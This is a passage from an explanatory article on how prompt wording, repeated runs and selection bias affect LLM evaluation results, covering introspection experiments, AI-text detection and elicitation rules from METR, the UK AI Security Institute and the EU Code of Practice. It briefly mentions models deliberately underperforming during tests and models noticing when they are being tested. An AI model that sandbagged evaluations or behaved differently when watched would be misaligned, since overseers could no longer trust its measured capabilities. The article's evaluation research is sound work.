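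The number of runs needed depends on the task. Yagubyan's judges needed 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which studied whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests, a single run matched the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs were enough for 95%. Both studies slightly overstate how often small samples match the majority, because they drew those samples from the same runs that determined the majority.

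Adding items usually makes an accuracy estimate more precise than repeating runs on the same items. Suppose a model is 70% accurate and departs from its usual answer to each item 5% of the time. On 200 items, going from one run to ten reduces the standard error of its accuracy only from 3.2 points to 2.9. Testing 2,000 different items once would reduce it to 1.0. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two prompts on the same items, because differences in item difficulty then cancel out. If the prompts are equally good on every item, ten runs of each reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.2 points to 0.7. The evaluator should average the runs for each item before testing whether the difference is significant, so that the sample size is counted as 200 rather than 2,000.

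### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose the bakery writes 20 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 70%, tests them on the same 200 messages and reports the best score. Each score has a standard error of:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will therefore look too good by about:

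1.87 × 3.2 ≈ 6 points

The bakery would expect to report 76% for a prompt that is no better than the other 19. In practice, errors aren't independent, because a confusing message tends to defeat many prompts at once. If the errors have a correlation of r, the shared part raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't help any one prompt to win. The expected excess is then:

1.87 × 3.2 × √(1 − r)

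With r = 0.6, this is still about 4 points.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of messages and report its accuracy on a held-out set. The winner's luck doesn't carry over to new messages, so its expected score there is its true 70%. This works only if the held-out set isn't used to choose the prompt. If the bakery dislikes the result, rewords the prompt and retests it on the same messages, it is using the held-out set to choose. The same applies to adjusting a threshold, a parser or a set of worked examples after seeing the held-out scores.

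Testing more versions of one prompt than of another can bias a comparison in the same way. In this example, if an evaluator tries 20 versions of a reframed question but only one direct question, and reports the best score for each, the reframing starts with an expected advantage of 4 to 6 points.

Tom Silver deliberately created a misleading comparison for *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026). He reworded a prompt until GPT-4.1 solved eight of ten planning problems, then reworded it to lower the score until the model solved only three. The higher-scoring prompt had the model narrate a story in which the plan unfolds, while the lower-scoring one had it plan step by step. Silver argues that a reviewer who saw either prompt in a paper couldn't tell how much it had been tuned. He calls a result improved by tuning on the test items "false progress".

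Ten problems are too few to show that these two prompts really differ. Even if the better prompt solved every problem the worse one solved, plus five more, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06. Selecting the best and worst prompts for comparison could also create the whole gap by chance. If 20 prompts each had a 55% chance of solving any problem, with independent errors, the best would score about 83% on average and the worst about 26%. With errors correlated at 0.6, the averages would be roughly 74% and 36%.

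Silver does not object to tuning prompts on separate data, and a gain that persists on a held-out set is real. He recommends describing the tuning process as fully as possible, and passes on a colleague's suggestion to also report results for paraphrases of the final prompt. Those results would show whether the score depends on one lucky phrasing, but they might not show whether the prompt's approach happens to suit the test items, because the paraphrases would share that approach.

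### Measuring sensitivity to wording

After running several variants, an evaluator can summarise the results in different ways. Each summary can mislead.

| Measure | What it can miss or exaggerate |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Hides differences between prompts |
| Standard deviation | Includes differences due to chance |
| Best score minus worst score | Tends to grow with the number of prompts |
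| Worst score | Can reflect one strange prompt or bad luck |
| Share of items whose answer flips | Includes flips that would happen without any rewording |

The gap between the best and worst scores is especially easy to misread because chance alone can produce a large gap, which grows with the number of prompts. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 200 items, the expected gap is about 12 percentage points when their errors are independent and 8 when their errors correlate at 0.6. With 100 prompts, the expected gaps are about 16 and 10 points, respectively.

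Researchers also count flips in different ways. Yagubyan's rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the majority, while *BiAxisBias* counted how often two answers differ from each other, which gives a higher rate for the same behaviour. For example, if 14% of the verdicts on an item differ from the majority, two verdicts picked at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

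Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures of how answers vary over a set of paraphrases. Sensitivity applies to a single item. On a yes/no task, if p is the share of paraphrases that produce a Yes:

sensitivity = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if every paraphrase produces the same answer and 1 if the answers split evenly. With 30 paraphrases, a split of 27 to 3 gives 0.47. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the bakery could use it to find unstable messages before anyone has labelled them.

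Consistency compares two items of the same class. If the shares of Yes for the two items are p and q:

consistency = 1 − |p − q|

Suppose the model recognises one complaint with 90% of the prompt paraphrases, but another with only 40%. The consistency of this pair is 0.5. Errica and colleagues average this score over all pairs in a class.

Sensitivity and consistency don't measure whether the answers are right, so a model that always answers Yes gets the best possible value on both. Errica and colleagues tested 30 paraphrases on the two-class task RTE. With a simple prompt, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B had similar sensitivities (0.16 and 0.20) but very different accuracies (57% and 81%). Adding one worked example per class to the prompt lowered Llama's sensitivity to 0.05 and raised its accuracy to 82%.

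Errica and colleagues also used sensitivity to repair a prompt. In a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the ten questions on which Llama was most sensitive to wording all asked about dates. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt assigning dates to the category "Number". Over 30 paraphrases, correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. The added sentence resolved an ambiguity, but the researchers wrote it after looking at these same questions. A fair estimate of the gain would need new questions, including some that aren't about dates, in case the sentence causes errors elsewhere.

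### Estimating scores over many prompts

Instead of looking for one correct wording, an evaluator can treat each wording as a sample from the many that people might use. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did this with 20 models, most of them open models with at most 15 billion parameters. For two of their three benchmarks, they had about 200 paraphrases per task. They reported the average score over paraphrases, the maximum, and a combination of the two:

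combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best prompt but averaged only 0.17 across prompts. Its combined score is the maximum multiplied by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average, or 0.74 × 0.43 ≈ 0.32.

The selection problem is severe for the maximum because Mizrahi and colleagues tested each paraphrase on only 100 items. With 200 equally good prompts and a true accuracy of 70%, the best prompt would score about 13 points too high if errors were independent, or 8 if they correlated at 0.6. An error of that size can't explain Falcon's result, but it could change the ranking of models with similar maximums. The researchers advise developers to check the winning prompt on new samples.

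Testing every item under hundreds of prompts is also expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduced the cost with a method called PromptEval, which borrows a statistical model from educational testing. In its simplest form, the model gives each prompt a quality θ and each item a difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

The evaluator runs a small share of all prompt-item pairs, chosen so that every prompt and every item appears about equally often. A program estimates θ and β from these results and predicts the results for the remaining pairs. Averaging the real and predicted results for each prompt gives its estimated score, and these scores form a distribution. The median describes a typical prompt, and the 5th percentile a poor one. On MMLU, this method estimated the distribution over 100 templates with about as much computation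 as running two templates in full. Estimates for the very best and worst prompts generally needed more data.

The assumption behind this simple statistical model can fail on yes/no tasks. A prompt that makes the LLM more likely to answer Yes will raise its accuracy when the correct answer is Yes and lower it when the correct answer is No, so no single value of θ can describe the prompt's performance on both classes. Estimating a separate distribution for each class would avoid this problem.

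Maia Polo and colleagues ran 100 prompt templates on 15 open models. Within one MMLU subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points, but the differences were much smaller when averaged over all 57 subjects. A subject has about 250 questions on average, so the best and worst of 100 equally good templates could differ by around 10 points by chance if their errors correlated at 0.6. Some of the gap within subjects may therefore disappear on new questions.

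The distribution also depends on which prompts the evaluator includes, a choice that Maia Polo and colleagues leave open. For instance, testing a hundred variations in punctuation would reveal little about how results change when the evaluator replaces the direct question with a different one.

Later work focuses more on repeated runs. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times on data science tasks. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) describes a method by Lior and colleagues (2025) for calculating how many runs a reliable evaluation needs.

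Zhan and colleagues combine repeated runs with matched wordings, and report the mean score, the score under the worst wording, the gap between best and worst, and changes in the ranking of models. When they replaced the plain instruction with "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs changed order. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth among eleven models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Strong models can therefore still be sensitive to wording, even though GPT 5.4 was stable under Çelebi and Penczynski's paraphrases. The two studies used very different tasks, and an awkward instruction about length may be harder to follow than a paraphrased definition of a promise.

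### When the prompt changes the conclusion

Prompt choice can also affect research that uses a model's labels as data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from small models in about half. Missed effects were more common than false discoveries.

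Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in these errors. Yet by choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrases, the researchers could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Both results can hold because each additional wording gives a researcher another chance to find a false positive, even if wording makes little difference on average. At the usual false-positive rate of 5%, 56 independent attempts would produce at least one false positive 94% of the time.

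Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. An evaluator comparing prompts has the same reason to report every variant. If the evaluator tried only one prompt, a score of 76% on 200 items is fairly good evidence that its true accuracy is above 70%, but the best of 20 prompts with a true accuracy of 70% would be expected to score about 76% by chance.

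## What success or failure under one wording shows about capability

A fair comparison can establish that one prompt works better than another, but it doesn't settle what the scores mean for the model's capability. If the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts, success under one prompt shows that a prompt can elicit the ability, while failure shows only that this particular prompt didn't elicit it.

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model can recognise complaints. A model with this ability would pass the test under 40% of reasonable prompts, while a model without it would pass only 2% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model has the ability after each result:

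after a pass = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) ≈ 95%

after a failure = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98) ≈ 38%

| Result | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| One pass | 95% |
| One pass on a test that a model without the ability passes 30% of the time | 57% |
| One failure | 38% |
| Five failures with independent prompts | 8% |
| Five failures with prompts that share the same flaw | 38% |

A pass is strong evidence that a model has an ability only if the test is hard to pass without it. Failures under several prompts can be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but only if the prompts are different enough that they wouldn't all fail for some other shared reason.

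### Prompts that give the answer away

A prompt can raise the score by containing part of the work the model is being tested on. The bakery could introduce the message about the late cake with "This customer is upset about a delivery", which gives away the answer. It could explain that an order arriving after the event counts as a complaint, which supplies the rule. Or it could add "Customers often complain politely", which might help the model interpret the message or might only make it more likely to answer Yes in general.

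To check whether the introduction gives away the answer, the bakery can put it before a message from a satisfied customer. If the model still answers Yes, it is following the introduction. To check whether a wording makes the model more likely to answer Yes in general, the bakery can compare false-alarm rates across wordings, or the AUC if it has the model's probabilities.

It is legitimate to supply a rule in the prompt, but success then shows only that the model can apply the rule, not that it already knew it. The sentence about dates that Errica and colleagues added to their prompt was such a rule. The difference may not matter to the bakery, which can put the rule in every prompt, but it matters if people who don't know the rule will use the model.

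The test items can also make a task easier than it looks. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B could learn from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations, which looked like evidence that it could inspect them. But in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers only on the unprocessed input words, and these predicted the labels at least as well. When they used arbitrary labels that could not be predicted from the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

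### Asking a model about an injected concept

A more direct test is to change a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To inject a concept such as "bread", Lindsey added the pattern of activity associated with that word to the model's activations. Lindsey told the model that half of the trials would include an injection and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

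With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never reported one.

A vaguer question produced more yes answers but weaker evidence of detection. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, which gives a d' of about 0.6. The original prompt produced no false alarms in 100 trials. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 3%, about the highest rate compatible with that result, d' would be at least 1.0. The explanation seems to have helped the model tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

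In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Thebes tried a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024. Thebes injected a concept only while the model read the first part of the conversation, then removed it before the question. At first the model seemed to fail, because it answered No whether or not a concept had been injected. Thebes then looked at the probability of Yes and added text explaining how a model could access its earlier activations.

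The table shows the results for the concept "cat". The last column, calculated from the published probabilities, is the change in the logit margin caused by the injection.

| Question and added text | Yes without injection | Yes with injection | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection question, no added text | 0.15% | 0.52% | +1.3 |
| Injection question, explanation | 0.76% | 53.1% | +5.0 |
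| Injection question, explanation with the wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | +2.1 |
| Injection question, filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | +5.4 |
| Unrelated questions, explanation | 0.001% | 0.005% | +1.6 |

The explanation could not have revealed the answer, since it was the same on trials with and without an injection. It also did more than make the model likelier to say Yes regardless of injection. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with nine concepts. With the explanation, the average probability of Yes rose from 0.2% to 0.8% on control trials and from 0.3% to 39.9% on injected trials. The logit margin rose by about 1.4 on control trials and 5.4 on injected ones.

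It is less clear that the explanation's content helped. The program injected the concept into the whole first message, so any added text gave the injection more words to act on. Thebes concluded that length was not the only cause, because filler text raised the probability of Yes to only 4%. But the injection changed the margin slightly more with the filler than with the explanation. For this concept, the explanation's advantage over filler seems to have come from a lower threshold for saying Yes.

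Results for other prompts also suggest that a better explanation does not always reveal the ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 combinations of question and added text. The highest balanced accuracy, 84%, came from combining filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially prominent. The explanation that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

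### What the yes answers show

Injecting a concept might make all of a model's answers less certain, including its answer to whether a concept was injected. To test this, researchers ask unrelated questions whose answer is clearly No, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. If Yes becomes more likely for these questions too, the model may not have detected the injection.

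Such a change can look small when measured in probability. If the probability of Yes starts at 0.001%, adding 5 to the logit margin raises it only to 0.15%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe changes below 0.2% on such questions as negligible, but a change that small in probability could be as large in logits as the whole effect Thebes found with the explanation. In Thebes's test, the logit margin on unrelated questions moved by about 1.6, so a general effect could explain part of the result for "cat" but probably not most of it.

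*Introspection or entropy?* makes the same criticism of using answer rates or probabilities as a control, and compares logit margins in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted the margin by almost the same amount on the question about injection as on unrelated questions. But the difference between the two shifts varied widely across models, from about +4.1 to −2.8. The models were also no more likely to say Yes when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one.

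A different question can provide evidence that the yes/no question can't. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest early injection raised Llama-3.1-8B's margin for Yes over No by 3.19 on the question about injection and by 3.22 on unrelated questions. The apparent detection was therefore just a general shift towards Yes. The researchers then injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, which a general preference for Yes can't explain.

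Even a well-controlled success may show a more modest ability than the question suggests. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying the injected concept, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They may have detected something unusual without identifying a change to their activations as the cause.

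Changing the model can also reveal abilities that don't show in its usual answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma-3-27B's activations raised its detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that training had suppressed the model's reports of injected concepts. It doesn't show that a prompt could get the same performance from the unaltered model.

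### Failing to recognise AI-written text

Laubrock's study of German texts shows that the same kind of failure can arise in very different ways. In a pilot, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a person or an AI had written short chat messages. Students had written the human messages, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages. Under five versions of the prompt, no model identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

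The models also rated their confidence, and those ratings changed the picture. The ranges show how the AUC varied with the prompt.

| Model | AUC of confidence ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20–0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53–0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63–0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69–0.90 |

Under the simple signal detection model, an AUC of 0.90 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 82% with the right threshold. Much of Opus 4.6's failure, at least under its best prompt, therefore came from a poorly placed threshold. Its failure under the five prompts was weak evidence that it couldn't do the task, because it answered "AI" too rarely under all of them. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, had an AUC below 0.5, so it tended to treat the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones.

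In the main study, Laubrock tested six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The texts included segments of newspaper articles, summaries of textbook chapters, and the chat messages, cut to 25 words. The messages were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them.

For each text, Laubrock measured how much more likely the model was to answer "KI" (German for AI) than "Mensch" (human), and averaged this over both orders of the options. The table compares d' for these answers with d' for probes on the models' activations and for simple classifiers that used only word frequencies.

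| Texts | Probes, median | Word frequencies | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | 1.73 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | AUC of at least 0.99 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | AUC of at least 0.99 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

Qwen3-8B has the lowest value, −1.01, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.24. This means that in about three quarters of pairs, the model favored "AI" more strongly on the human text than on the AI text. Moving the threshold can't correct this, just as it couldn't correct Qwen3-4B's swapped labels on the logic task.

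The order may have been reversed partly because the models relied on the wrong signs. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. But the AI messages in this collection were less formal than the students'. Laubrock suggests that the models may have applied an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but the study couldn't test this directly.

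The signs of AI authorship also differ between kinds of text. A probe that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages backwards, with a d' of about −0.5 for the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. A model could therefore have a rule that works for news and still do worse than chance on chats.

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 still ranked the chat messages backwards when Laubrock paraphrased the question or put it before the text. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt improved the ranking in 8 of 11 model versions, but the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B remained below chance. Failure under several prompts is better evidence that a model lacks the ability than failure under one. However, these models are small, and the confidence ratings from Opus 4.6 suggest that larger models may be able to do much better.

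### When training repairs the answers

Post-training lowered d', a measure of how well a model tells two categories apart, by an average of 0.34 on the AI-writing task, although the effect varied with the model and the prompt. To see whether post-training always makes judgments worse, Laubrock also asked the models about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." On these statements, post-training corrected several models' answers.

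In every base model, a probe perfectly separated true from false negated statements. Two of the models separated them much less well in their answers, and both answered "False" almost every time. The table shows d' for the answers, which can't be estimated above 4.54 with this number of statements.

| Model | Base model | After learning from example conversations | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
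| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

These base models seem to have answered according to whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". A probe trained on ordinary statements made the same mistake when Laubrock applied it to negated ones. Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3 7B already answered correctly before post-training.

To find where fine-tuning repaired the base models' answers, Laubrock copied activations from each fine-tuned model into its base model, at layer 16 of 32 and at the words after the statement. This raised d' from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. The later layers of the base models could therefore give the right answers once they received suitable activations.

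The repair changed how the models represented the statement, not only how they read that representation. In OLMo 2, much of the repair first appeared in the activations for the statement itself, and copying only those activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model had information about the truth of the statement, but not in a form that its later layers used correctly.

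The training data may explain why the two tasks changed in opposite directions. Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true or false in the data for OLMo 2 and Apertus, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. This is only a correlation, so a further experiment changed the training data directly.

The researcher fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts, and trained a comparison version with random labels instead.

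| Test texts | d' with random labels | d' with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on the correct labels helped the model recognise AI-written news and, to a lesser extent, AI-written textbook summaries, but it made the model's answers on the chat messages worse. This fits the earlier finding that signs of AI authorship in news can suggest human authorship in chats. The model had learned a useful rule but not a general ability to recognise AI writing.

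### Why decodable information is not yet an ability

The probe results do not show that the models knew the answers, because a probe learns from labelled examples which features indicate each class. A model may contain those features without having a rule that connects them to the question. Finding that rule is part of the task, and training the probe does that part for the model.

The word-frequency classifiers used only the texts and did as well as the probes, or better. The information was therefore in the texts before a language model had processed them, so detecting it with a probe doesn't show that the model can judge who wrote a text. On the chat messages, even a probe on the average of the input words' representations, taken before the first layer, had a d' of 1.48.

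A successful probe still helps explain a failure, because it rules out the possibility that the model discarded the relevant information before it answered. It also suggests that a small amount of training might produce the ability, as it did for news texts. Evaluators concerned about what someone could train a model to do should therefore take a successful probe seriously. But to show that the existing model has the ability, they need a method that gets the model itself to answer new items correctly.

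Worked examples in a prompt can improve performance in two ways. If they only correct the model's threshold for answering yes, as they mostly did for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, then the model could already tell the two classes apart. If they teach the model which features matter, the success depends on both the model and the examples. Changing the examples while keeping the test items fixed can help distinguish these explanations, especially if the evaluator also measures the AUC without examples.

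### What counts as being able

Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability requires a model to succeed reliably when it tries, which helps explain why a failure is ambiguous. A model that completes "All in all, the film was" with "great" may not be trying to choose between the labels "positive" and "negative". Its failure to produce a label is therefore weak evidence that it can't classify the review.

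By the same definition, a success shows capability only if it is reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about a fifth of the injected concepts, so it would be misleading to say without qualification that it can detect them. It is more accurate to say that it sometimes can, with a specific prompt and specific injection settings.

A model can also fail because a test usually requires more than the ability the evaluator wants to measure, as with the yes/no questions about grammar. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank found that such extra demands lowered performance more in models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding prompt can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between a small model and a large one.

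In a possible example from the injection experiments, Macar and colleagues found that requiring a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" format suppressed detection in Gemma-3-27B but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. An evaluator who used only that format could have concluded that Gemma lacked an ability it showed under other prompts.

People who want to use a model may reasonably object that these accounts are too generous. Suppose Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries only when a dealer asks in one exact sentence. He has some relevant skill, but a museum that hired him as an expert would be disappointed, because the job includes answering questions in ordinary wording. On this view, reliability under ordinary wording is part of the ability, and extra demands count as a distraction only if they don't occur in normal use.

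Explaining away every failure is also a danger, as one side in the dispute over grammar pointed out. An evaluator can avoid this by stating the claim more precisely. "The model can recognise complaints" is hard to refute, because someone might always find a better prompt. A serious attempt could refute a more specific claim, such as "A skilled person with 100 labelled messages and a day to write prompts can get the model to 85% balanced accuracy on new messages."

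These views conflict less once a claim about ability states the prompts, examples and effort involved. An accurate description of Kevin's ability can include both that he can identify vases when the dealer asks and that he can't yet do the museum's job.

### Which score to use

Because these are different claims, they need different statistics.

| Purpose | Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
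| Assessing risk | Could someone get the model to do this? | Best prompt, tested again on held-out items |
| Planning ordinary use | How well will it work for the people using it? | Average or median over wordings they would use |
| Testing robustness | How badly could it fail when the wording changes? | Worst prompt, tested again on held-out items |

The average score over prompts can understate a model's risk, because a person who wants to misuse the model needs only one prompt that works. Even the best measured score isn't an upper limit on the model's capability, since someone else may find a better prompt.

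The best prompt's score overestimates performance in ordinary use unless everyone will use that prompt. If customers write their own questions, the evaluator should sample the wordings they actually use. If the bakery puts one fixed prompt into its software, that prompt's score on new messages matters much more than the average over other wordings.

A model's lowest score across prompts measures robustness only if all the prompts ask the same question. A negated question with a reversed answer key could make any model score very badly. The prompt with the lowest score also needs a second test, because chance tends to make it look worse than it is, just as it makes the highest-scoring prompt look better.

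The choice of prompt can change which model seems more capable. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 75.2% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had 50.1% when neither received added text. With the explanation, Llama-3.3-70B fell to 37.9% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose to 69.6%. Comparing what each model can do requires a similar effort to find a good prompt for each, even though giving both the same prompt is fair in one sense.

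Which score matters may depend on why researchers are measuring the ability. Some want to change a model's activations during safety tests so that it behaves as if nobody were testing it. That plan could fail if any likely prompt lets the model notice the change, so they need to know the best detection score across prompts. Other researchers hope that models can report problems in their own activations. They need detection to work under both ordinary and awkward prompts, so an 84% score from the best of 24 combinations would give them little assurance.

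## How evaluators elicit and report capability

When a decision depends on a test score, the choice of prompt can change the decision. Suppose a company will add safeguards to a new model if its balanced accuracy at spotting security flaws in code reaches 75%. The model scores 54% when asked directly whether each snippet has a flaw, so the company releases it without the safeguards. A better prompt would have raised the score to 79%, and an attacker who finds that prompt gains an ability the company thought the model lacked.

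Tuning prompts on the test items overstates a model's capability. A hospital that tries 20 prompts on the same doctors' notes and relies on the best score may adopt a model that falls short of the hospital's standard on new notes.

### Searching for a better prompt

Guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities is mostly meant to prevent underestimates. According to research cited by the UK's AI Security Institute, elicitation can improve performance as much as training a model with 5 to 20 times more computing power. The institute's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for its researchers. They set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also look for egregious failures to fix and work through prompt techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning.

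The checklist also covers data leakage, in which information from the test items influences the method under test, such as when evaluators use the held-out set to choose or reword a prompt.

The institute's researchers record negative results as well as positive ones, which shows how many attempts a success took. But they do this to share knowledge within the institute, and its description of the protocol doesn't set rules for public reports, a minimum number of prompts, or a point at which to stop searching.

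How hard evaluators should search for better prompts depends partly on who might misuse the model. The institute notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. In the example about security flaws, the same model gets 54% for a novice who asks the direct question and 79% for someone skilled at writing prompts, and each figure is accurate for that kind of user.

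METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an example protocol for risks from autonomous systems (METR, 2024). The protocol includes guidance on elicitation gaps, where a model could do more than the evaluators got it to do. METR suggests that its elicitation guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

METR's guide to its evaluation resources also warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they dismiss real failures as spurious, meaning caused by something other than a lack of ability. On a yes/no test, the difference between real and spurious failures can be fairly clear. If the model replies "This code lets anyone log in without a password" and the parser finds no "Yes", the evaluator can fix the parser and rescore every reply. But if the model answers "No" and the evaluator adds a sentence about passwords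 to the prompt, the next score partly measures the effect of that hint.

### The EU's Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, sets elicitation requirements for developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must also match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and test it with tools like those they expect its users to have. The Code lists prompt engineering as one suitable method, alongside fine-tuning and changing how much computing power the model uses to answer.

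These requirements are demanding but vague about prompt wording. The Code doesn't specify how many prompts to try or how to choose among them. Its glossary lists ways to show that a result is sound, including large samples, separate training and test data, and reruns with prompts of different strength. These are only examples, so a company could try to show that a result is sound without varying the prompt. The Code also requires companies to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms during tests, but trying more prompts may not be enough to reveal such underperformance.

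The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Teams must also have enough computing power for reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's logits, from which they can calculate an AUC.

Regulators can learn much more than the public about how a company tested its model. Companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They have to publish only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A company could therefore give the AI Office every prompt it used without publishing any of them.

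The choice of prompt can affect which duties apply under the Code. A model is exempt from external evaluation and from the published summary if it is similar to, or safer than, a model already judged safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

Suppose the older model scores 74% with a prompt its developers tuned for it, and the new model scores 73% with the same prompt. The new model seems to meet this condition, but it might have scored 81% with a prompt tuned for it. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement errors, but it does not explicitly require evaluators to search equally hard for each model's best prompt.

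The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, so companies can choose other ways to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

### The STREAM reporting standard

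*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed proposal for public reporting. They consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 criteria for reports on tests related to chemical and biological weapons. A report can earn zero, half a point or a full point on each criterion. The score measures the quality of the report, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks if the company describes it well.

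To earn half a point for elicitation, a company must briefly describe how it prompted the model, how it sampled replies, and what tools it provided. For a full point, it must also describe how it designed its prompts, with examples if possible, and report settings such as temperature and maximum reply length.

The standard is stricter about prompts for automated graders. For full credit, a company that uses a language model to grade answers must provide an example of the grading prompt, which it may redact. It must also report how well the grader agreed with human experts or another automated grader, or explain why it made no comparison.

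These rules matter for yes/no tasks because graders often make yes/no judgments themselves, such as whether each step of a laboratory procedure is correct. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which the rank correlation between the grader and human experts is about 0.8. But a grader can correlate highly with experts and still be too lenient. If experts find 2, 4 and 6 correct steps in three answers and the grader finds 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is perfect but every score is too high. Hit and false-alarm rates for individual steps would reveal this leniency.

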